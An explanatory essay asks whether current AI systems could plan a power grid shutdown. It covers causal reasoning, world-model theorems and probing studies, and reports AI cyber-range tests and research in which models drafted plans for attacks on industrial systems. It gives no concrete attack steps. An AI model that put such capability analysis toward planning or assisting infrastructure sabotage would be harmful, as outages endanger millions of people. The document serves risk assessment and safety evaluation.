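# Could current AI systems plan a power grid shutdown? Causal reasoning, planning and infrastructure risk

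## What would an AI system need to understand and do?

A power grid is the network of power stations, lines and control rooms that supplies a region with electricity. Computers monitor and control much of it, so hackers could try to sabotage it. AI systems have become much better at computer security work, and researchers now ask how much these systems could help with such an attack. The answer depends largely on whether AI systems of late 2026 understand cause and effect, and can plan over many steps, well enough to work out how to shut a grid down.

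Some prominent researchers think language models, which developers train to predict the next piece of text, can't plan. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now runs a company building an alternative, told an audience in April 2026 that almost none of today's AI systems that take actions can predict what those actions will do, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) argues that language models perform approximate retrieval, meaning they rebuild likely text from patterns in their training data. On this view, a model can produce text that resembles a plan for shutting down a grid, but nothing in the process establishes that the plan would work.

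The other side points to what models did in 2026. In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest simulated attack on a company network without human help (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Six weeks earlier, the security company Frenos had published research in which some models produced plans for attacks on industrial systems (Sabin, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, 2026). If a model completes a long attack, whether it "really" planned may seem irrelevant.

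The two sides disagree less than it seems. LeCun was talking about the physical world, while AISI's test took place in a computer network, where the result of an action comes back as text. Kambhampati accepts that the models often succeed but disputes the explanation. The explanation matters because a system that succeeds by retrieval should do well in situations that resemble its training and badly in others. A system with a causal model, meaning a representation of what causes what, could work out the effect of a change that nobody has written about.

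### Language models, reasoning models and agents

Training a language model starts with a very large collection of text, cut into short pieces called tokens. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a 50% chance and about 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. Developers repeat this over the whole collection and usually train the model further to follow instructions. The penalty depends only on the text, not on causes, actions or goals, and for this reason Kambhampati expects only retrieval from these models. However, the text includes engineering manuals and accident reports, and a model may have to represent how machines behave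 in order to predict such text well.

Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, get additional training in which they write a long stretch of intermediate text before answering, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tends to lead to correct answers. Code and mathematics suit this method because programs and proofs can be checked. Researchers agree that it improves results but disagree about why, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports. Kambhampati compares the intermediate text to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words needn't mean anything as long as they help bring out the answer. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the model reasons as a human would. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute cautions that the written steps may not match what goes on inside the model. So a sensible-looking chain of steps is weak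 evidence that a model worked out the consequences of a plan. It is also harder to train a model this way to plan for a particular power grid, because such plans can't be checked quickly and automatically, as code can, unless somebody has built a good simulator of that grid.

On its own, a language model only returns text. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, sees the results and chooses its next action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. The software that makes this possible is called a harness. It gives the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far, the model writes a command, and the harness runs it and adds the output to the record. The cycle then repeats. A harness can also store notes for the model or check its work. Kambhampati and Mitchell both attribute part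 of the best systems' performance to this ordinary software, so a test score reflects both the model and the harness. Frenos used a fairly simple harness, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said that a more capable one could have given the models a greater advantage.

The loop also weakens LeCun's objection somewhat. An agent that predicts badly can still make progress by trying things and reading the error messages, provided that it can recover from its mistakes. Many mistakes in a computer network are recoverable, but some in a physical system are not.

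### Four abilities behind one plan

Suppose a family wants to renovate an old house while living in it. They want a new kitchen, new wiring, a better bathroom and one wall removed to join two rooms. Anyone who has read a few renovation guides can write the plan, and so can a language model: clear the rooms, take out the wall, run the wires and pipes, plaster, lay the floors, fit the kitchen, paint. Every step belongs in the plan and the order is the usual one, but the plan may still be wrong for this house in four ways.

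*Knowing how the system works.* Planning a grid shutdown would require knowledge of the particular grid as well as of how grids work in general. Most of what a language model knows is general. Such knowledge is like a book on building, which explains that some walls carry weight and others only divide rooms, but not which kind a wall in a particular house is.

*Predicting what an action does.* Suppose the wall does carry weight. If the builders remove it without putting in a beam, the floor above sags and the tiles in the upstairs bathroom crack. To foresee this, the planner has to predict the next state of the house from its present state and an action. LeCun defines a world model in nearly the same way, and says that a system with one can plan by trying out an action in the model before taking it in the world.

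The system has to put many dependent steps in order. Each constraint may be simple, but satisfying all of them at once is hard. In a home renovation, for example, a beam takes six weeks to arrive. Nobody can order it until an engineer has measured the opening, and the engineer can't measure until someone has stripped the plaster. An inspector has to see the new wiring before the plasterer covers it, and the family needs a working bathroom every day.

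An AI system would need to revise its plan when the grid responds unexpectedly. In a home renovation, for example, an electrician might lift a floorboard and find rot. The floor then has to be repaired before the wiring, and there is nowhere to put the new kitchen that arrives on Thursday. A good planner works out which parts of the old plan can be kept, rather than continuing down the list.

Kambhampati similarly distinguishes having planning knowledge (the available actions, what each requires and brings about, and the standard recipes) from assembling it into a plan that someone could execute. He thinks many claims about the planning ability of language models confuse the two. His example is a wedding plan, which easily passes for complete because nobody intends to execute it line by line. He also mentions tourists who were disappointed when they tried to use travel guidebooks that sellers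 had generated with language models. The faults in such plans are mostly in how the items fit together, so a reader who checks the items one at a time will miss them.

Plan revision gets less attention than it deserves. Early descriptions of language-model agents included it. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), for example, split planning into formulating a plan and then reflecting on it and changing it as the task goes on. Suppose, for illustration, that a job has 40 steps, all of which have to be right, and a planner gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole job succeeds about 45% of the time (0.98 to the power of 40). If the planner notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors before they do damage, the success rate rises to about 92%. Real errors aren't independent, and some can't be repaired, but for long jobs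 the ability to recover can matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

A system can have one of these abilities without the others. Mathur points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a model can know about cybersecurity and still struggle to make a series of decisions on its own. Even a hard electrical engineering exam mainly tests knowledge.

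### Making a plan, carrying it out, and who does which

In the Frenos research, the models received information about possible targets and had to produce a plan by piecing together the steps towards an objective. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack or defence skill, where an agent has to carry out the steps to reach its objective. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes these ranges as requiring both sustained planning and execution.

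Each type of test can miss flaws in planning. Someone who grades a written plan can overlook a fault that would have stopped it in practice. In a range, the fault would stop the agent, but the agent may finish by trial and repair without ever having had a good plan. That hardly matters for most purposes, but it matters a great deal when a failed attempt would alert the target system's operators or permanently change the system, because much of the plan then has to be right beforehand.

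Carrying out a plan also takes things that reasoning can't supply, such as access to the target systems and people who can do different jobs at the same time. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds no single narrow technical bottleneck in the very largest attacks. It suggests that the main constraint may be the operational capacity to coordinate many capabilities against dozens to hundreds of targets. If that is right, most attackers would still be far from able to cause a blackout, even with a perfect plan.

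An AI agent acting alone needs all four abilities, but a person and an AI assistant can divide them between themselves. How much more the person can achieve with the system than without it is usually called uplift. An experienced engineer can find and fix the flaws in a model's draft, but a novice can't and may not even notice them. Kambhampati compares the expert's role to that of the questioner of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. An expert who keeps prompting a model until the plan is right has supplied much of the judgement, perhaps without meaning to.

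The Clever Hans effect is a flaw in experiments that measure what a model can do alone, but it is no reason to think the risk is lower, since a real attacker may well be an expert willing to supply the judgement. AISI's December test covered agents acting alone. It did not measure how much the same models could help a human attacker, though the institute noted that a person steering the agent could improve the results, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GovAI adds that the most capable states may already have what they need for a very large attack, so they may have the least need for an AI system's plan even though they are best placed to use one.

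### The grid and the computers that run it

Office IT handles information such as email, files and payroll, while operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical processes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, and its examples include industrial control systems, building automation and transport.

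OT has different priorities from office IT. An office can switch off its mail server for an hour to install an update, but a water plant or power station often can't stop, and a mistake there can injure someone. Julia O'Toole, a security executive quoted in Industrial Cyber's *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity*, says that OT security has to put availability, safety and the environment first. Industrial systems can also react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, and Sabin notes that even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt essential operations. A wrong plan can therefore do harm even if it can't achieve its author's aim.

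Skill in IT doesn't automatically carry over to OT, and the two are easy to confuse when reading about tests. AISI's OT-focused range also contains ordinary IT sections, so an agent can fail the test without reaching the industrial part.

A grid has three physical layers. Generation is the power stations, wind farms and solar parks that produce electricity. Transmission carries it over long distances at high voltage, which wastes less energy. Distribution delivers it to streets and buildings at lower voltages. Operators in control centres monitor how much power is flowing where, tell power stations to produce more or less, and direct the switching of lines. Grids store little electricity relative to what they carry, so supply has to match demand from moment to moment. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that operators forecast demand from minutes to days ahead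 to keep the two in balance.

This arrangement makes prediction harder than it was in the house. A change in one place alters the flow of power elsewhere almost at once. Automatic equipment responds, and then operators do. Predicting the effect of an action therefore requires predicting all of those responses too.

### Three sizes of outage

"Shutting down the grid" can mean outages of very different sizes. A local outage leaves a neighbourhood or town without power, usually for hours. A regional outage affects several cities or a whole province and may last for hours or a day. A wide-area blackout affects millions of people across a large region, and governments worry most about one that lasts for days. The boundaries are rough, but what a planner has to get right changes considerably with the size of the outage.

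Planning a local outage might take only general knowledge and a short chain of steps, since much of what happens elsewhere on the grid would not matter. For a regional outage, the planner also has to understand the connections between distant parts of the network. A wide-area blackout normally involves a cascading failure, in which the loss of one part overloads or disconnects others, and how far it spreads depends on the condition of the whole grid at the time. If the blackout is to last for days, the plan also has to withstand the efforts of thousands of people who are working to restore power and know the system better than the attacker does. This places the greatest demands on the ability to predict events and revise the plan, which is where sceptics have the strongest doubts. In GovAI's largest scenario, around 100 million people lose power for roughly a week, at a cost it estimates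 at $100 billion.

Warnings about AI and infrastructure seldom specify the scale of an attack. In *Cyber chief*, a news release from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the agency's head expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. Such an attack would fulfil that forecast whether it cut power to one town for an afternoon or to the whole country for a week.

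## How does causal reasoning differ from pattern completion?

Predicting how an action will affect a power grid requires knowing more than which events usually occur together. Pattern completion answers by continuing regularities found in training text, without representing what causes them. This works well while the regularities hold, but an action can break them by changing one part of a system and leaving the other parts as they were. Causal reasoning starts from what causes what, so it can trace the effects of that change.

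Much of the mathematics for this distinction comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, another Turing Award winner. His framework is one of several, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) compare three in *Causal Inference*. All three require assumptions that a study of associations alone doesn't need.

### A storm, an alarm and an outage

A structural causal model is a set of equations for how the variables in a system get their values. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; a probability distribution over them; the variables inside the model; and a function for each inside variable that computes its value from some of the other inside variables and the background variables. Each function represents a mechanism, such as the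 way wind damages power lines, and stays the same unless somebody interferes with it.

Suppose a town has storms on 10% of days. A storm alarm sounds on 90% of stormy days and 10% of calm days. The power goes out on 30% of stormy days and 1% of calm days. The alarm doesn't affect outages, and the weather is the only thing that affects both. The model is storm = U₁, alarm = f(storm, U₂) and outage = g(storm, U₃), where the three U's are independent background variables. The outage equation leaves out the alarm because the alarm has no effect on outages.

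Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Association* concerns what one can infer from an observation. If the alarm is sounding, how likely is an outage? Over 1,000 typical days the expected counts are:

| | Stormy days | Calm days | All days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Days with an alarm | 90 | 90 | 180 |
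| Outages | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| Outages on days with an alarm | 27 | 0.9 | 27.9 |

So P(outage | alarm), the probability of an outage given an alarm, is 27.9/180, or 0.155. On days without an alarm, it is about 0.014. Someone deciding whether to charge a phone only needs to know that an outage is about 11 times as likely on days with an alarm, not why.

*Intervention* concerns what happens if somebody acts. Suppose a technician sets off the alarm. Pearl writes this as do(alarm), which replaces the alarm's own equation with a constant (alarm = on) and leaves every other equation unchanged. The weather no longer determines whether the alarm sounds, so the alarm no longer gives any information about the weather. The chance of a storm stays at 0.1, rather than rising to 0.5 as it does when we condition on the alarm, so P(outage | do(alarm)) = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039, the same as the overall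 chance of an outage. Using the observed figure to predict the effect of setting off the alarm would overestimate the chance of an outage by a factor of about four.

The error can also reverse the direction of an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary drug whose takers survive 74% of the time, against 32% for everyone else. But if doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and kills the rest. Doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only resistant people have, so the records make it look like a good drug for everyone.

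*Counterfactual* questions concern a particular case, such as whether yesterday's power outage would have happened without the storm. Pearl's method is to infer the background conditions from what happened, change the variable in question, and recompute the outcome under the same conditions. This requires the outage equation itself. Suppose U₃ describes the state of the lines and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. In a storm the power goes out if U₃ is below 0.3, and in calm weather only if it is below 0.01. Since the power went out in yesterday's storm, U₃ was below 0.3. Without the storm, the power would have gone out only if U₃ was below 0.01, which is one thirtieth of that range. The probability that the outage would not have happened without the storm is therefore 29/30, or about 0.97, which Pearl calls the probability of necessity.

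That equation assumes monotonicity, which here means that a storm never prevents an outage that would have happened in calm weather. In a second model, the power goes out on calm days when U₃ is above 0.99, perhaps because lines overheat in still air that wind would have cooled. The outage rates are still 30% and 1%, but now none of the outages in a storm would have happened in calm weather, so the answer is 1. Even an experimenter who could switch storms on and off couldn't tell the two models apart by counting outages.

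The difference between 0.97 and 1 hardly matters, but in other cases the possible values range from 0 to 1. Bareinboim and colleagues discuss a drug trial in which the treatment doesn't change the survival rate. Suppose half the patients live, with or without the drug. The drug may do nothing to anyone, or it may save half of them and kill the other half. If a patient took the drug and died, the probability that they would have lived without it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A short note, *3 layer causal hierarchy*, states that randomised trials can answer interventional questions, but counterfactual ones also need the structural equations or some of their properties, such as monotonicity.

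Someone planning to disrupt a grid would mostly need to predict the effects of interventions. If a step failed, they would also need counterfactual reasoning, because revising the plan would involve working out why the step failed and whether it would have worked under other conditions.

Ordinary language blurs the levels, which makes it hard to tell which kind of reasoning a language model is doing. *CoBe*, a benchmark by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues for counterfactual editing of short texts, uses a classic example from philosophy. If Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, someone else did, because Kennedy certainly died. If Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, Kennedy would have lived, assuming that Oswald acted alone. The "if" clauses are almost identical, but the "didn't" sentence is about association and the "hadn't" sentence is counterfactual.

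Recent models sometimes complete a pattern when the task calls for causal reasoning. In one of the benchmark's stories, a professor notices that the sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the way to his observatory. One night he drives in silence and clouds hide a comet. Asked to rewrite the story as if he had played the music, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sky was clear. This continues the pattern, but it is wrong if music doesn't affect clouds. The frontier models in the study averaged about 54%, so such errors aren't confined to one story.

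### What observation can't settle

Suppose the town's records contain the alarms and the outages but not the weather. They fit the model above and a model in which the alarm itself causes outages, which occur with probability 0.155 when it sounds and 0.014 when it doesn't, equally well. In the second model, setting off the alarm leads to an outage 15.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% in the model above. A thousand more years of such records wouldn't show which model is right, because both predict the same pattern of alarms and outages.

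Adding the weather to the records rules out this rival model but not every rival. Bareinboim and colleagues show that, for any system whose variables are at all related, one can build a rival in which a single hidden cause sets all the variables at once. This model produces the same observations, but intervening on one variable never changes another. They also cover the case where none of the variables are related. Observations alone are therefore never enough to answer every question about the effects of interventions on a system.

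This is half of their causal hierarchy theorem. The other half is that even the results of every possible experiment almost never determine the answers to every counterfactual question. Exceptions exist, but a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models has zero probability of being one. The theorem covers models with finitely many variables and no causal loops. In practice, it means that causal conclusions require causal knowledge from somewhere.

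Bareinboim and colleagues add that causal inference is still possible despite the theorem. Observations plus the right assumptions are often enough, and Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, emphasizes stating those assumptions. In the storm example, the only assumption needed is that the weather, and nothing else, affects both the alarm and the outages. One can then estimate the outage rate if someone set off the alarm, without anyone having to touch it. This means taking the observed outage rate for each kind of weather when the alarm is sounding and weighting it by how common that weather is, which gives 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.039. It therefore matters a great deal whether language models' training supplies causal knowledge as well as records of what happened.

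### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models can't be causal. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A language model learns from text, not from physical measurements, so it can't infer a mechanism from data that the mechanism produced.
2. Nothing in its design states causal assumptions, as a set of structural equations would.
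3. By the causal hierarchy theorem, no system can draw causal conclusions from purely observational data.
4. Language models nevertheless answer some causal questions correctly.
5. The text they learn from contains causal facts that people have already established, so the correct answers come from reciting those facts.

A scientist could establish that altitude lowers temperature by analysing measurements from many mountains, while a language model can get the same fact from an encyclopedia article. Zečević and colleagues formalise this with what they call a meta structural causal model, whose *observations* contain answers to *interventional* questions about another system. An encyclopedia is a bit like that, because reading it is a form of observation and the text includes the fact that altitude causes changes in temperature. The researchers conjecture that whenever a language model answers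 a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training data and giving that answer minimised the training error.

They tested only part of this. They write that a proof would require finding the process that put the causal facts into the training text, showing that those facts are the answers that best satisfy the training objective, and showing that models give those answers. They considered the first two infeasible or nearly so and concentrated on the models' answers. They tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models of that period. On 20 questions about chains of causes (if A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?), GPT-3 got 45% right, rising to 100% when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-4 got them all right without examples, but an earlier version of the paper was already online, so the questions may have been in its training data. These results are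 consistent with both the parrot hypothesis and a model that can reason about simple chains. Much more capable models have appeared since.

The argument is weak where it combines the premise about text with the theorem. A log of the town's alarms and outages contains only observations, but text also describes interventions and their results, in reports of drug trials, accident investigations, repair manuals and forum posts by people who changed a setting and wrote down what happened. In Pearl's terms these are interventional facts, so the theorem doesn't apply to a system that learns from them. Zečević and colleagues acknowledge this and call it a loophole in the theorem, but it means that the theorem no longer supports the claim that language models *cannot* be causal. That claim then rests entirely on the conjecture, and especially on the word "only". The theorem doesn't rule out that a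 model that had read separately that storms bring down lines and that fallen lines cut off houses might combine the two facts to answer a question that no text answers.

The premise about design is also weaker than it looks. Engineers can reason about causes without explicit structural equations in their brains, so the lack of them in a neural network doesn't show that it can't. Whether a network has learned something that serves the same purpose as those equations is an empirical question, and some researchers try to answer it by examining the network's internals.

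Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, offer a different reply to the pessimists. They suggest that someone who reads about other people's experiments could learn *how to experiment* as well as the facts reported, and then discover new facts by experimenting. They trained an agent only to imitate recordings of an expert working with small systems of five variables, A to E. The expert first intervened on each variable to see what it affected, then chose the best action for raising a particular variable. In the recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly, but in the test, D was on the main route for influencing E. The agent discovered this through its own interventions and scored close to the best possible result. Its choices matched the expert strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating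 whichever action had given the highest value before.

Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could also apply such strategies to new cases after a few examples with explanations. This is good evidence that passive training can teach more than recitation. However, the agent had to be able to intervene during the test rather than only watch, and an attacker could seldom do that on a live grid.

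The premise that language models learn only from text has also become less accurate. Reasoning models are partly trained with reinforcement learning, which Bareinboim and colleagues place on the level of intervention because the learner acts and sees what follows. An agent that learns by running commands and reading the output receives a lot of interventional data, but only about the system it acts on. Thousands of hours in simulated computer networks can teach an agent what its commands do to computers, but not how power flows shift when a line disconnects. For that, the agent still depends on what people have written.

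The parrots argument therefore fails as a proof of impossibility, but it leaves a reasonable worry about grids. How a particular grid would respond to a particular change at a given time usually isn't in any text, so a system that could only recite text couldn't predict the response.

### Do capable agents have to learn causal models?

The arguments so far concern what a system can learn from its training data. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, instead starts from how well a system performs. It proves that an agent that keeps making good decisions across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

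Suppose a power company uses an agent to decide each morning whether to call in a repair crew, and calling pays off if the chance of an outage is above 10%. When the alarm sounds on an ordinary day, the chance is 15.5%, so the agent should call. One morning the company sets off the alarm as a test and tells the agent. The chance of an outage is now 3.9%, so the agent should not call, but an agent that only continues the usual pattern will call anyway. To get this case right, the agent has to treat the alarm as a sign of storms, not as a cause of outages. Other changes will test other parts of its knowledge.

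The proof uses this intuition to recover the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose somebody forces a storm to occur and then, with probability 1 − r, prevents any outage. The chance of an outage is 0.3r, so a good agent calls the crew when r is above one third. An observer who doesn't know the figure 0.3 can vary r, find where the agent's decision changes, and calculate 0.1 ÷ (1/3) = 0.3. Richens and Everitt show that mixing interventions in this way can recover the whole causal graph, and all the probabilities, for everything that affects the outcome. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the recovered model is only approximately right. Its errors shrink in proportion as the decisions improve, though it may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after such interventions.

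The result depends on demanding assumptions. The agent has to do well after interventions on every relevant variable, and after random mixtures of them. Its decision also can't affect the environment, just as calling the crew neither causes nor prevents an outage. That excludes any agent trying to change the grid, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. They also assume that the agent knows what has changed, which makes the result stronger, because an agent that needs a causal model even then also needs one when it has to notice the change by itself.

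Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents that do act on their environment. Instead of changing the environment, they vary the goals. The environment has a set of states, and each action leads from one state to others with certain probabilities. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to that length, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. They prove that one can then recover the probability P of any transition from the agent's choices alone, with an error no larger than

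√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The observer again gives the agent a choice, this time a goal that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's action reveals which way is more likely to succeed, and with enough such choices, the observer can narrow down the probabilities. The longer the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate its implicit world model must be, even if the agent fails fairly often.

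For an agent that handles sequences of 50 sub-goals with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10 for a transition that happens 30% of the time and about 0.02 for one that happens 1% of the time. The second bound is twice the probability itself, so an agent could meet it without knowing anything useful about the transition. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents needn't learn rare transitions. Large blackouts are rare, so an agent could run a grid competently from day to day without having learned how it collapses.

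The theorem does not apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about its environment. Agents need world models only for goals that take several steps, including any that require a long plan.

This theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, the rules never change, the agent sees the complete state, and it can get from any state to any other. The last assumption fails if the agent can do permanent damage. To see how much the competence requirement matters, Richens and colleagues ran experiments in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability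 and Stochasticity* (2026) later extended the theory to cases where the agent doesn't see the complete state, as did *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which deals with decisions under uncertainty.

A world model in this sense is also less than a full causal model. It includes the effects of the agent's own actions, but it may not show which of two variables influences the other when both change in the same time step. An agent could predict exactly how each of its controls affects the pressure and temperature readings without being able to tell whether pressure drives temperature or the reverse. That is enough to reach new goals in a familiar plant, but it may not be enough once somebody modifies the plant. As Richens and colleagues point out, adapting to a new environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing a new goal in a familiar one.

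### What the theorems don't prove about language models

Both theorems have the form "if an agent is this competent, it must have learned a model". Neither provides evidence that a particular language model is this competent. A sceptic such as Kambhampati and someone impressed by recent agents can therefore both accept the proofs while disagreeing about whether language models meet the condition. The theorems do rule out a system that generalises to many kinds of new multi-step goals without having learned anything about how its environment works.

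The successes of 2026 don't show that the best agents have causal models. The theorems require reliable success across many goals or many changes, while a successful run covers one goal in one environment. The proof for acting agents needs only a fairly small set of well-chosen goals, so someone could in principle run the procedure on a language model in a small simulated environment. A clear positive result would show only that the system has a model of that environment.

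The theorems also don't guarantee that training will produce the competence they describe. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one, and in that case it can't become robust either. Rewarding a system for doing well in many environments encourages it to learn causal structure, but the data must still contain the information needed to learn it.

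Richens and colleagues prove only that a qualifying agent's choices contain the information in a world model. They don't prove that the agent uses this information to plan, and they make no claim about what it "knows" in a deeper sense.

Agent developers still treat the question as open. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem about acting agents as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. It also calls world modelling a crucial missing piece in research on language-model agents, which has focused almost entirely on choosing actions. These claims are compatible if today's agents aren't yet as general as the theorem requires. The project trains a language model specifically to predict how an agent's environment will respond.

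Poor performance doesn't prove that a model lacks causal knowledge either. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have learned how its environment works and still make bad choices because it plans badly. Their method could then miss the agent's world model, but researchers might find it by examining the agent's internal activity.

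## Do language models contain models of the world?

The theorems in the previous section connect competence with world models, but only experiments can show whether a particular network has learned a world model. Researchers test for one in two ways. They can read the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), change some of them and see whether the answer changes to match. Or they can look only at the network's answers and check whether, taken together, they fit a single consistent world. The two methods have led to opposite conclusions about the same network.

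### Reading a board from a list of moves

The best-known early evidence comes from Othello, a game where two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, without the board or the rules.

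After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory can't explain this, because Li and colleagues also trained a version without any games that start with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

To test whether the network represented the state of the board, they trained a probe, a small separate classifier that uses the network's activations to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. The trained network's activations therefore contained much more information about the board.

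However, activations can carry information that the network never uses, just as the storm alarm in the earlier example carried information about outages without causing any. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations until the probe read one square differently, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. For another 1,000 positions, which no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The network had not been trained on any game with those boards, so it couldn't have been continuing a memorized one. This is much stronger evidence than decoding, because it shows that the network used the represented board to predict moves.

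One weakness was that linear probes, the simplest kind, got more than 20% of squares wrong, so the more complicated probe may have computed part of the board layout itself rather than reading it from the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, answered this by finding a linear representation that labels discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that they all learn the board layout.

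### Good directions from an impossible map

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model by itself, because in some settings almost any move is legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, where the only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, still moves legally in more than 99% of positions.

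They proposed a stricter test. If two routes bring a taxi to the same corner with the same destination still ahead, any directions that are valid after one route are also valid after the other, so a network with a consistent map should treat the two alike.

They applied this test to networks trained on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varied traffic conditions, and a third from random wandering. All three gave valid directions for at least 96% of new trips, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. They did much worse on the stricter test, where a perfect score is 1. Vafa and colleagues also introduced detours, replacing some of the network's turns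 with random legal ones and letting it continue from there:

| Network trained on | Score on the stricter test | Valid routes without detours | With 1% of turns replaced | With 10% replaced | With 75% replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, varied traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

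The shortest routes in the training data averaged just under 40 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of such routes would contain one. Since 31% of the first network's routes failed, a single detour must often have been enough to cause a failure.

Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the third network's routes, and even this map had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors, and the map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the real map.

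In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same network's activations and found the map there. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They then changed the network's representation of the taxi's position to a different intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network gave the correct turn from the new position. It never did so without the change, and did so only 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection instead. Another test looked at whether the network could predict the next state from a state and an action, as a world model does. They inserted an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's representation grew most. It was the correct next one for 77% of streets.

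The network failed because it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position on this map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, so the signal for one partly activates others. The signal for the true position is usually the strongest, but it becomes much weaker when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Another intersection's signal can then be stronger, and the network may give a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi actually is. Trips at that stage made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. The errors therefore cluster in the hardest parts of long trips, which may be why Vafa and colleagues' evenly scattered errors didn't produce the same map.

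When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of rides without illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a severe detour test, success rose from 63% to 72%. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so losing track of the position can't be the only cause of those failures.

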